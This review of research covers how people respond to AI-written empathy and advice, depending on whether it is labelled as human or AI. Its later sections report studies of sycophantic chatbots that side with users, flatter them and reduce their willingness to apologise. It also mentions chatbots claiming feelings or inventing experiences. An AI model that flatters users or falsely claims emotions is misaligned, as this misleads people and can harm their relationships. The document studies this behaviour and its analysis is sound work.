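Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is feeling some of it with them, and motivational empathy is caring about them and wanting to help. In one of the studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that each emphasised one part. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), which reports on a talk by study co-author Anat Perry, gives examples of the wording.

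| Part of empathy | Example of the wording | Effect of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (understanding) | "it seems like you're very angry or sad" | Almost none |
| Affective (sharing the feeling) | "I feel your pain" | Higher ratings |
| Motivational (caring) | "I'm here for you" | Higher ratings |

The pattern resembles Yin and colleagues' finding that the AI label reduced feelings of connection more than perceived accuracy. Both results probably arise because people can check whether a reply is right that they are angry, but not whether anyone shares their anger or intends to support them.

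Zhao's results point the same way, though less firmly. The label significantly affected ratings of sharing and caring but not of understanding (p = 0.078), and Zhao does not report a test of whether the three effects differ. The pattern did not appear in Rubin and colleagues' first study but did in their second. The best evidence for it is their later study that varied the wording.

Festor and colleagues present their experiments on relationship advice as a challenge to this finding because, in the second experiment, the label significantly affected ratings of shared emotion but not of care. Their results are closer to Rubin and colleagues' than this suggests. The effect on care only just missed their strict significance threshold (p = 0.012), and the label's effect was clearest for shared emotion, weaker for care and weakest for understanding. Their participants were also reading replies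 meant for other people, so they had less reason to mind who was promising to care.

GPT-4's advice still scored higher than people's for care, 4.28 against 3.93 on a five-point scale, and the advantage was about the same whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. It did not score higher for shared emotion. Readers can apparently see a message as caring even when they know a program wrote it. However, they were asked whether the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically, which is easier to believe of a chatbot than that it is really concerned about the reader.

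Compliments can be sorted in a similar way. "Your second paragraph answers the objection" gives a judgement that the writer can check, whereas "I'm so proud of you" claims a feeling. If the pattern Rubin and colleagues found for comfort carries over to praise, knowing that the speaker is a machine should weaken the effect of the second compliment more than the first. This prediction still needs to be tested.

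### Suspecting that a person had help

Perry became interested in the subject because of Koko, a free, anonymous peer-support service. According to The Justice, Koko let users write messages with help from AI. Koko's chief executive, Robert Morris, said people rated the assisted messages significantly higher than the human-written ones, but the experiment caused controversy and Koko removed the feature.

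Rubin and colleagues found something similar in the human-label group, who weren't told that AI might be involved. The researchers asked these people how much they thought AI had helped with the reply, which AI had in fact written entirely. The more help people suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply.

Zhao reports no significant effect of suspicion, but that test compared the effect of suspecting AI help in the human-label group with the effect of suspecting human help in the AI-label group. Rubin and colleagues' claim concerns only the human-label group. In that group, Zhao's published coefficients imply that empathy ratings were about 0.3 points lower for each extra standard deviation of suspicion (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.6). The replication therefore agrees with the original study better than Zhao's discussion suggests.

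Suspicion may not have caused the low ratings in either study. Bland replies may have lowered the ratings and also made people suspicious, as with the learners who doubted Morris and Maes's teaching assistant. To find out whether suspicion itself lowers ratings, an experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen people that their correspondent had used AI.

If suspicion does lower ratings, the gap between the two labels understates what people lose when they are sure that no person is involved, because some of the human-label group already had doubts. Suspicion would also hurt people who write their own messages. European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* warns that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes them all. A reader could then treat a condolence letter that took an hour to write like one generated from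 a quick prompt.

### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a human, and varied the length of the wait. Many chose to wait. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people chose to wait for a human who would only read what they had written and not reply.

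The magazine Nautilus reports that 40 per cent of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a person's reply. Few troubles of the kind people describe in an online study would still need a reply after two years, so these participants were probably expressing a belief that a person should read what they wrote, more than a plan to wait that long. The other 60 per cent preferred the chatbot to a two-year wait.

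People only mildly preferred human replies when there was no wait involved. In the first three studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants imagined a series of events, such as a father's sudden death. For each event, they chose between two accurately labelled decks of replies, one marked "HUMAN" and the other "AI". They picked the human deck 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time.

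Participants nevertheless rated the AI's replies higher. On a seven-point scale of how heard they felt, the AI's replies scored 0.84 points above the human ones in the second study. The gap was only 0.21 in the third, where the human replies were ones that earlier judges had rated as highly empathic or that trained crisis responders had written. Participants read a reply after every choice, so they had 16 or 20 chances to notice which deck they liked better, yet most still chose the other deck more often. A fourth study used situations from people's own lives.

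These ratings do not contradict those of Rubin and colleagues, because the AI's better wording could raise ratings more than its label lowers them. People also rated an AI reply only after asking for one. But their choices show that a reply's rating is a poor guide to whether someone wants it. A company that measured only satisfaction with its support messages would overlook customers who had wanted a person to reply.

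### Whether comfort has to cost somebody something

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that an AI gives up nothing to reply, so its reply doesn't show that the recipient is important to anyone. People have limited time and energy, so a friend who listens for an hour has given up some of both. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that the recipient can learn something about the future from such a sacrifice. If a woman unexpectedly stays behind to ask a colleague about his sick parent, the two colleagues may be closer than either had thought, and she may help him again. The recipient learns less about the future from concern that is automated or takes little effort.

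This theory explains several of the results. It predicts that the label should matter most for sharing and caring, and that a person who replies with AI's help should get less credit. It also explains why some people would wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. They would receive no words, so they must have wanted the person's attention.

Part of the pattern might have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve effort, however. A chatbot that says it feels someone's pain is making a false claim, and the AI label lets the reader recognize that. "It seems like you're very angry" can be true whether a person or an AI writes it. The label might therefore weaken a reply's effect most when it reveals that a claim is false.

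Cases where people suspect AI help could separate these two explanations. A friend who uses a chatbot to polish a message may mean all of it, so if the recipient values it less, the more likely reason is that she put in less effort. Rubin and colleagues' result therefore gives some support to Perry's theory, but it isn't decisive, because some participants may have suspected that the chatbot wrote the whole message and that nobody meant it.

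The idea that people value a human reply as a sign of future commitment also doesn't fit the experiments well. The supposed human was an anonymous stranger in an online study, whom the recipient could never turn to later. People may have treated his reply as a sign of commitment out of habit, much as Nass and Moon explain people's politeness to computers. But they may also simply have liked knowing that somebody had heard them, whether or not it led to anything.

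People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort. In the second study with the decks of replies, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale was associated with a rise in feeling heard of 1.09 points for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. This supports Perry, since effort seemed to be more strongly associated with feeling heard when it came from a person. But participants also rated the AI's effort about 0.8 points higher than the humans', which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They may have been rating how thorough the reply was, since they are unlikely to have thought the AI had made a sacrifice, and people who like a reply tend to rate it highly on any question. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) takes a better approach, reporting experiments that deliberately varied how much effort the storyteller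 and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

### The case for comfort without a comforter

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that feeling understood and cared for benefits a person whatever produced the feeling, and it sets aside whether a machine can empathise. People become absorbed in television characters they know to be fictional, and they may be able to feel cared for by a chatbot in the same way. They also tell virtual agents things they would keep from other people, because they worry less about being judged.

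Inzlicht and colleagues describe faults in human empathy too. People tire of giving it, avoid giving it to strangers and give it more readily to members of their own group. The researchers found none of these faults in ChatGPT, but their evidence came from their own trial conversations with it.

Inzlicht and colleagues conceded that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort, but called this an open empirical question. Rubin and colleagues have since partly answered it, in Perry's favour. Inzlicht and colleagues can fairly respond that they never proposed giving anyone an AI reply under a human label, which is what the human-label groups received, because they consider hiding the source dishonest and manipulative. The practical choice is between a reply openly labelled as AI and whatever else the person could get. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the openly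 labelled AI reply did about as well as one from a well-meaning stranger. For someone awake with worry at two in the morning, the alternative may be no reply, and comparing two labels doesn't measure how much better an AI's reply is than none.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* seems to strengthen this case, though its evidence comes from onlookers rather than the people receiving the replies. In four experiments with 556 people, readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than selected human ones, even when they knew who had written each. They also rated the AI replies above those of crisis responders. Inzlicht, who co-wrote the paper, and colleagues had argued that the recipient's view matters more than an onlooker's.

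Perry's side can answer that comfort has purposes beyond making someone feel better. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin and another of Rubin's co-authors, makes this argument in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Empathy between people builds relationships they can rely on later. Someone who takes every problem to a chatbot may feel better each time but still have nobody to drive her to hospital. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that people who get used to constant sympathy from AI may be disappointed when their friends can offer less.

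*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains why a chatbot's promises are a poor sign of commitment. The model computes a reply only when a new message arrives, and it does not wait or worry between messages. A companion app sends a good-morning message because a scheduling program has prompted the model to write one. "I'm here for you" is in one respect truer of a chatbot than of most friends, because the chatbot will almost certainly answer tomorrow night, but the promise is not evidence that anyone would give up an evening for the user.

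### What the two sides agree on

Ong and Amit Goldenberg, a co-author of the 2025 studies, reviewed this research with Inzlicht and Perry in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). Inzlicht and Perry had taken opposite sides, but the four agreed on an account of the evidence. In their account, people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language (the "AI advantage"), but rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI (the "AI penalty"). They also describe a paradox in which people still prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it or have sometimes rated the AI's more highly.

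The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how much these findings matter. The penalty is modest in the studies that report its size, and good wording can offset it in questionnaire ratings. Someone who cares mainly about relief in the moment can reasonably conclude that a labelled chatbot offers a good deal of it, while someone who sees empathy as part of friendship will give more weight to people's choices than to their ratings. Some of the disagreement also comes from the word "empathy". Mark Davis, a psychologist quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, wants researchers to stop asking whether AI provides "empathy" and to say whether they mean understanding, compassion or something else. Rubin and colleagues' evidence suggests that the answer depends on which of these is meant.

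Both sides worry that some validation leaves people worse off. Inzlicht and colleagues warned in 2024 that unconditional sympathy could encourage someone to exploit people close to them, and Ong warns that validating language can do serious harm in the wrong context. An AI label may make such a reply feel a little less caring without making it less persuasive. Rubin and colleagues measured how replies felt but not what people decided afterward, which Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied using flattering advice.

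## Flattering advice labelled as human or as AI

Someone who asks for advice after quarrelling with a friend may be told she did nothing wrong and, if she believes it, have less reason to apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reassurance has less effect when people think it came from a machine.

The researchers first measured how often chatbots give such reassurance. Eleven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the person asking in every post, but the models sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases on average.

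The size of this excess depends on which humans the models are compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their response to Meng (2026), Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and much else. Their baselines came from outsiders with no stake in the dispute. They call it an open question whether a sister would take the user's side more or less readily than strangers on Reddit.

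### The same verdict from a person or a machine

In study 2b, the experiment on labels, 801 people each read one of four disputes adapted from the forum, on matters such as household responsibilities and extended family. They imagined being the person the forum had blamed, but did not know its verdict. Each participant then read a reply saying that they had been in the right or in the wrong. The researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. In fact, AI had generated all the replies.

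In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the validating replies were GPT-4o's own answers to the posts. GPT-4o produced the critical replies by rewriting these answers in the same style, using the arguments of the forum members who had blamed the poster. The two kinds of reply therefore gave different reasons as well as different verdicts.

Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and then rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to apologise, to do something to improve the situation, and to change something about themselves, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a single score. The table shows differences in points on scales that go up to 7. The results are from the original article, to which Science published a correction on 10 April 2026.

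| | Validating rather than critical reply | Human rather than AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +1.55 | Not significant |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | Not significant |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Performance trust in the adviser | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Willingness to return to the adviser | +0.96 | +0.67 |

The first two rows measure influence, on which the verdict had a large effect and the label had no detectable effect. The other rows measure what participants thought of the adviser and the reply, which the label affected substantially. For moral trust, which covers qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, the label mattered more than whether the adviser had taken the participant's side.

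Participants thus thought less of an AI adviser but showed no sign of being less swayed by its verdict. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's shoppers thought poorly of a store that flattered them but still came to favour it, and Lipnevich and Smith's students rated the computer's comments lower but used them about as well.

This gap may exist partly because advice contains arguments. A reader told that a brother-in-law had no right to expect dinner without warning can consider whether that is true, whoever said it. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the AI label mainly weakened the effect of claims to share a feeling or to care. A verdict on a dispute contains few such claims, so the label should do little to weaken its effect.

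The questions about trust may also exaggerate the gap. They measure whether people think the adviser has integrity and goodwill, and someone may think a program has neither but still consider its advice sound. A low score for moral trust would then reflect that person's view of what a program is, and there is no reason to expect that view to make them more careful.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

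Cheng and colleagues conclude that "explicit disclosure of AI authorship does not diminish its persuasive impact". That is stronger than their result.

If people discount an AI's verdict, those it validates should feel less right than they would after the same words from a person, and those it criticises should feel less wrong. These shifts cancel out in the overall average, so the important test is the interaction between label and verdict, which shows whether the gap between validated and criticised participants is smaller under the AI label.

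The intervals that Cheng and colleagues publish for the effects of validation imply a margin of error of nearly half a point for the interaction between validation and label. An experiment this precise has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the label's influence only if the label changes the effect on feeling right by about 0.7 points, nearly half of the effect itself. For making amends, the label would have to change the effect by almost two thirds. If the AI label really removed a fifth of the effect on feeling right, the researchers would have missed this about three times in four.

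The result makes it very unlikely that an AI label cancels the influence of validation. But the label could easily weaken that influence modestly, which might matter across the many people who now ask chatbots about their relationships.

The disputes were also imaginary. Participants knew the other person only from a short description, had no history with them and would never have to face them. With so little information, they may have relied heavily on the reply. In a real quarrel, people can weigh the advice against their own memories and have more reason to care who is on their side, so the label could matter more or less than it did here.

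The replies labelled as human may not have sounded human, because the researchers used the neutral, machine-like versions for everyone. Participants' ratings show that many took the label seriously, but some may have doubted it, as many of Morris and Maes's learners did. Such doubt would make any effect of the label harder to find.

Study 2b changed what people believed about the source, which should have more effect than a reminder that the source is an AI. Its null result is therefore some reason to expect little from reminders. A plain AI notice also had no detectable effect in a later trial by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

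### Advice that seems objective

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in study 2b how objective the adviser had seemed. Validation had a stronger effect on those who rated the adviser as more objective. If the coefficients are read in the usual way, each additional point of perceived objectivity increased validation's effect on feeling right by 0.72 and changed its effect on willingness to make amends by a further −0.52.

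People often think of machines as neutral, which could help explain why the label made so little difference to influence. Jung and colleagues' "machine heuristic" is a version of this belief. An AI label might make a verdict seem more impartial but the adviser less trustworthy, and the two effects could offset each other. A friend who says "you were right" may just be loyal. A program seems to have no such motive, though its training may have given it a strong tendency to agree.

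The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though, because participants rated objectivity after reading the verdict, and people who find a verdict convincing are likely to call its source objective. To test whether apparent objectivity increases influence, an experimenter would have to vary how objective the adviser seems, for example by telling some participants that it tends to side with whoever is asking.

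When participants in the live-chat experiment (study 3) described the chatbot in their own words, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to a validating chatbot as after talking to a critical one, according to the preprint. Some called a validating chatbot "fair" or free from bias.

### A warm or a machine-like tone

If people respond socially to a chatbot, its validation should affect them more when its tone is friendly. Study 2a tested this with 804 people and the same four disputes. This time everyone knew the reply came from AI. Half the replies were neutral and machine-like, and half made the same points in the casual, personal tone of a close friend.

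Validation again had large effects, raising the sense of being right by 2.07 points and lowering willingness to make amends by 1.34. Tone had no significant effect on either and did not significantly change the effect of validation. Cheng and colleagues infer that making chatbots sound less friendly is unlikely to protect users. The margin of error was about as wide as in study 2b, so a modest effect of tone is possible here too.

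Tone may have had some effect on trust. The article reports a negative interaction between warm style and validation for moral trust (−0.57), meaning that together they raised it by less than their separate effects would suggest. This is weak evidence, because the interval only just excludes zero and the preprint reports the same figures for willingness to return, not moral trust. The result is consistent with Sun and Wang's finding that compliments and agreement seem less authentic together.

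The results for influence fit the idea that readers are persuaded mainly by the arguments in a reply. A reader who wants to know whether she treated her flatmate badly gets the same reasons from a chatty reply as from a dry one. The results also mean that a chatbot can flatter effectively without sounding flattering.

### Conflicts from people's own lives

Study 3 gives a better idea of how much validation influences people in real disputes. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall a conflict of their own, such as one in which they had excluded someone or interfered in someone's business. The 800 people in the analysis then discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and another to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

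People who talked to the validating version felt more in the right by 1.03 points (interval 0.81 to 1.26), or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The published percentages imply averages of about 5.2 out of 7 for this group and 4.2 for the other. People in the validating group were also less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points (interval 0.22 to 0.75), or roughly 0.25 standard deviations.

These effects are smaller than those in the imagined disputes, especially for making amends, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. They are still notable given that each participant had only one conversation and knew it was with a machine. Participants also rated the validating chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again.

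But the experiment does not show that validation alone produced the differences. Given its instructions, the critical chatbot probably made people feel less right than they had before, and if so, it caused some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because, they reported, people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A group that had no conversation at all would have avoided this problem.

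The experiment also measured participants' intentions, not their conduct. The closest the paper comes to measuring behaviour is the letters participants wrote to the other person, though writing an apology for a survey is much easier than delivering one. Of the participants who received non-validating advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who received validating advice.

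Since everyone in study 3 knew that the adviser was a machine, it cannot show how much that knowledge protected them.

### Political messages with an AI label

Outside personal advice, the best evidence on labels and influence comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, then showed them a message GPT-4o had written in favour of it and asked again. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

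The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much more or less persuasive they were when labelled as AI.

| AI label compared with | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| No label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

This is a more precise test than study 2b. The AI label could have removed at most about 18 per cent of the messages' effect compared with no label, and at most about 30 per cent compared with the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the estimated loss compared with the human label grew to 1.82 points, with an interval that only just included zero (−3.74 to 0.10). The comparison with no label hardly changed.

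So it may make a small difference whether people believe a machine or a human expert wrote a message, but adding an AI label to an unsigned message seems to make very little difference. The second comparison is the relevant one for a labelling law, because human-written text would normally have no label. In the group without a label, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message and 31 per cent thought AI had, so most people who saw the label would not otherwise have thought the message came from AI.

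The results are less clear for older people. Among them, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues also examined education, party, knowledge of the subject and experience with AI, but found no such difference for any of these.

Unlike study 2b, this experiment found no gap between judgement and influence. The label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on their willingness to share it. This may be partly because the word "expert" gave the AI a credential that most chatbots' notices would not. The messages were also factual. According to Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers asked for appeals to evidence and expert endorsement, and chose policies on which few people had firm views. They ran the survey in July 2024, before many people had got used to current chatbots. The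 messages did not praise the reader, so the experiment supports Cheng and colleagues' claim about persuasion in general more than their claim about flattery.

Other studies differ on how much a label matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one experiment with the same pattern as study 2b: people thought an AI source less competent but were no less willing to use its advice. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. This result need not conflict with Gallegos and colleagues', because someone can judge an argument unpersuasive and still shift towards its position.

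Studies of conversations about conspiracy theories conflict more directly. Gallegos and colleagues cite one in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in such theories about equally, whatever they thought it was. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues in which a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. In that study, the AI label weakened a helpful correction. People may be more inclined to ask who is speaking when they dislike what they hear. If so, an AI label would protect them least from flattery, but neither study tested this.

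### Whether flattering advice makes decisions worse

Everyone in Cheng and colleagues' experiments received advice from a chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether people would be better off without it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no chatbot advice and found much more reassuring results.

About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study. The decisions included splitting three dollars with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

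The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measures. It tended to agree with users and flatter them, and about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If people took what it said at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected this.

Instead, the two sides moved closer together. Their choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and by 0.22 less with one, a reduction of about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, people who had used the chatbot also made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations.

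A second version of the chatbot had instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning. About 77 per cent of its considerations supported the user, and the benefit nearly disappeared, with a reduction of 0.03 that was not statistically significant. The extra sycophancy therefore made a difference, but even this version did not leave people significantly further apart than no advice did.

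The two research teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In both sets of experiments, a more validating chatbot left people closer to their first view than a less validating one did. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the validating chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. However, the alternatives were different in the two studies, and people may prefer validation to hearing that they behaved badly and still not want more of it than an ordinary chatbot already gives. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every model favoured the user's leaning on average, but there was no significant trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

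Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn how agreeable chatbots are and allow for it, much as an employer learns to discount a generous referee's praise. This knowledge would be more useful than an AI label, which identifies the source but not how far to trust its approval. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less. But the researchers could not assign people to use AI frequently, and frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at getting information out of a chatbot.

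Flattery also seemed to matter less than the arguments. Across the conversations, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people moved, followed by agreement and then flattering language. This ranking is only correlational, since what the chatbot said also depended on what the user had told it, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no detectable difference.

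There are good reasons not to apply the reassuring result to quarrels. Deciding how much to pay for coffee does not threaten people's opinion of themselves, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved. They found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but the moral decisions they studied were mostly about dividing money or supporting policies, and none involved a hurt friend who expected an apology.

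A chatbot can also help more with a tax bill than with a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute much of the benefit to information. In their tasks the opening message described the decision, so the chatbot could supply facts and considerations that the user had missed. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side's account. Cheng and colleagues found that their validating chatbot was also less likely than the critical one to mention the other person's point of view, which is what someone deciding whether to apologise most needs to know.

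## Three weeks of validation from a chatbot known to be a machine

If people learn how agreeable chatbots are and allow for it, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, validation should gradually lose its effect on someone who gets it several times a week. Heyselaar's explanation for the failed politeness experiment implies something similar, since the novelty of a sympathetic machine should wear off. One conversation can't test either idea. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot twelve times in three weeks. The paper also reports four shorter studies. Everyone who used a chatbot knew that it was AI.

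### What people want from a friend and get from a chatbot

In study 1, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Some then thought of a person close to them, and others thought of an AI chatbot. They rated how important it would be to get four kinds of support from that source: emotional support (understanding and care), esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths), certainty about what to do, and practical information.

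In study 2, another 391 people discussed their situation with a chatbot and rated its support. The researchers had told one version to agree with the user's views and another to stay impartial and offer several perspectives. The table gives the effect sizes (d).

| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from AI | Validating AI rated above neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.77 | 0.54 |
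| Esteem | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People cared much less about getting sympathy and approval from a program than from a friend, but they noticed and appreciated both when a program gave them. These findings are compatible, since a passenger may not mind whether a bus driver is kind and still feel better when the driver is. No friends took part in Study 2, so it doesn't show that the chatbot's support was as good as a friend's.

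Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* compared the emotional support people expected from a conversation with how they rated it afterward. Participants said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, told them which kind it was, and gave them five minutes to talk. Beforehand, people expected more support from a human than from an AI (d = 0.43), but those who talked to the AI rated its support well above what they had expected (d = 0.91). Even people who had asked for a human but got the AI rated its support about as high as people who preferred the AI had expected it to be. Those who asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had hoped.

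### Twelve conversations

Study 4, the three-week trial, included 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to a validating chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Participants with a chatbot had four conversations a week and chose each subject from a list of 16. The researchers had picked subjects on which uncritical approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions. About 84 per cent of the people assigned to a chatbot completed all twelve sessions.

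People who talked to the validating chatbot felt more understood from the start than those who talked to the neutral one. The feeling grew in both groups over the three weeks, but faster in the validated group. No other rating of the conversations rose. Mood after the sessions and certainty about one's own view stayed flat or fell slightly. Over the whole trial, validated participants felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than the neutral group, but they were no more certain of their views.

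There is therefore no sign that people learned to discount the validation, or that they tired of it the way a regular user might tire of the formulaic replies in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

This research never varied the stated source, so it shows that validation still has an effect when people know it comes from a machine, but not how much that knowledge reduces the effect. Either of two facts might have put participants on guard, but they knew only that the chatbot was AI, not that the researchers had told it to agree with them.

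The comparison between the validating and neutral chatbots probably exaggerates the effect of validation from an ordinary chatbot. A second program removed any remaining affirmation from the neutral chatbot's replies, making them more impartial than those of most products. The subjects also gave the validating chatbot unusually good opportunities to approve of something doubtful.

### A warm manner that wears off

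Another long trial found that a chatbot's appeal does fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very sociable. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed an interest in the user.

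At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. The warm versions' effect on mood also shrank. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

Kirk and colleagues' results differ most clearly from Ibrahim and colleagues' on feeling understood. Warm versions scored about 10 points higher than cold ones, but scores fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster for the warm versions. One possible reason is that Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI, and connection is what an AI label reduced most in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Another possible reason is that warmth loses its appeal faster than validation.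 A chatbot's invented anecdotes may become tiresome after a week or two, whereas a reply that takes the user's side in a recent quarrel is about something new. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants also discussed government policy, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to show understanding. Nobody has compared these explanations in one trial.

Some of the growth in feeling understood probably has little to do with validation, since it also appeared in Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar pattern among 992 participants who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it with each session (d = 0.19) and rated it more competent and more useful. These ratings rose at much the same rate whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, a profile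 of the user or neither. Ibrahim and colleagues' decision to reset the chatbot's memory may therefore have made little difference, at least over a few weeks.

People can also grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. As the warm versions became less appealing, Kirk and colleagues' participants reported more sadness when their conversations ended, though most of this rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. On the last day, 44 per cent accepted an offer to say goodbye to the chatbot, even though it took extra time. People who had talked to it only once, a month earlier, were about half as likely to do so. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, but the result does not suggest that people become less polite to a machine after a month of using it.

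### How friends compare

Feeling understood by other people tends to have further benefits, such as making people more willing to admit they might be wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants validated by the chatbot were no more open to being wrong than the neutral group (d = 0.01) and felt no more understood by the people in their lives (d = −0.08, not significant).

The validated group did come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by those people. The neutral group rated those people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on a seven-point scale of feeling understood. In the validated group, the gap was only 0.13 points.

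Validated participants were also less satisfied with their social contact outside the trial, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20, interval roughly 0.05 to 0.35). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group. The difference in satisfaction is small, and both groups were fairly content. Ibrahim and colleagues planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The result also doesn't show that satisfaction fell, because the published comparison is with users of a neutral chatbot. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so it provides no week-by-week ratings for comparison.

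Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. In their analysis, the narrower gap between chatbot and people statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for it on its own. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the gap is calculated partly from how well people felt their friends understood them. Someone whose sister had been short with her all week would report both a narrower gap and less satisfying company, whatever the chatbot had said.

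Study 3 offers some independent support. After one conversation with either the validating or the neutral chatbot, 592 people thought about discussing the same problem with someone they would normally confide in. Compared with the neutral group, those who had talked to the validating chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These were only expectations, and the real conversation might have gone well. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether the chatbot had turned people against the friends and relatives they were complaining about, but in a separate study of 1,099 people, one validating conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

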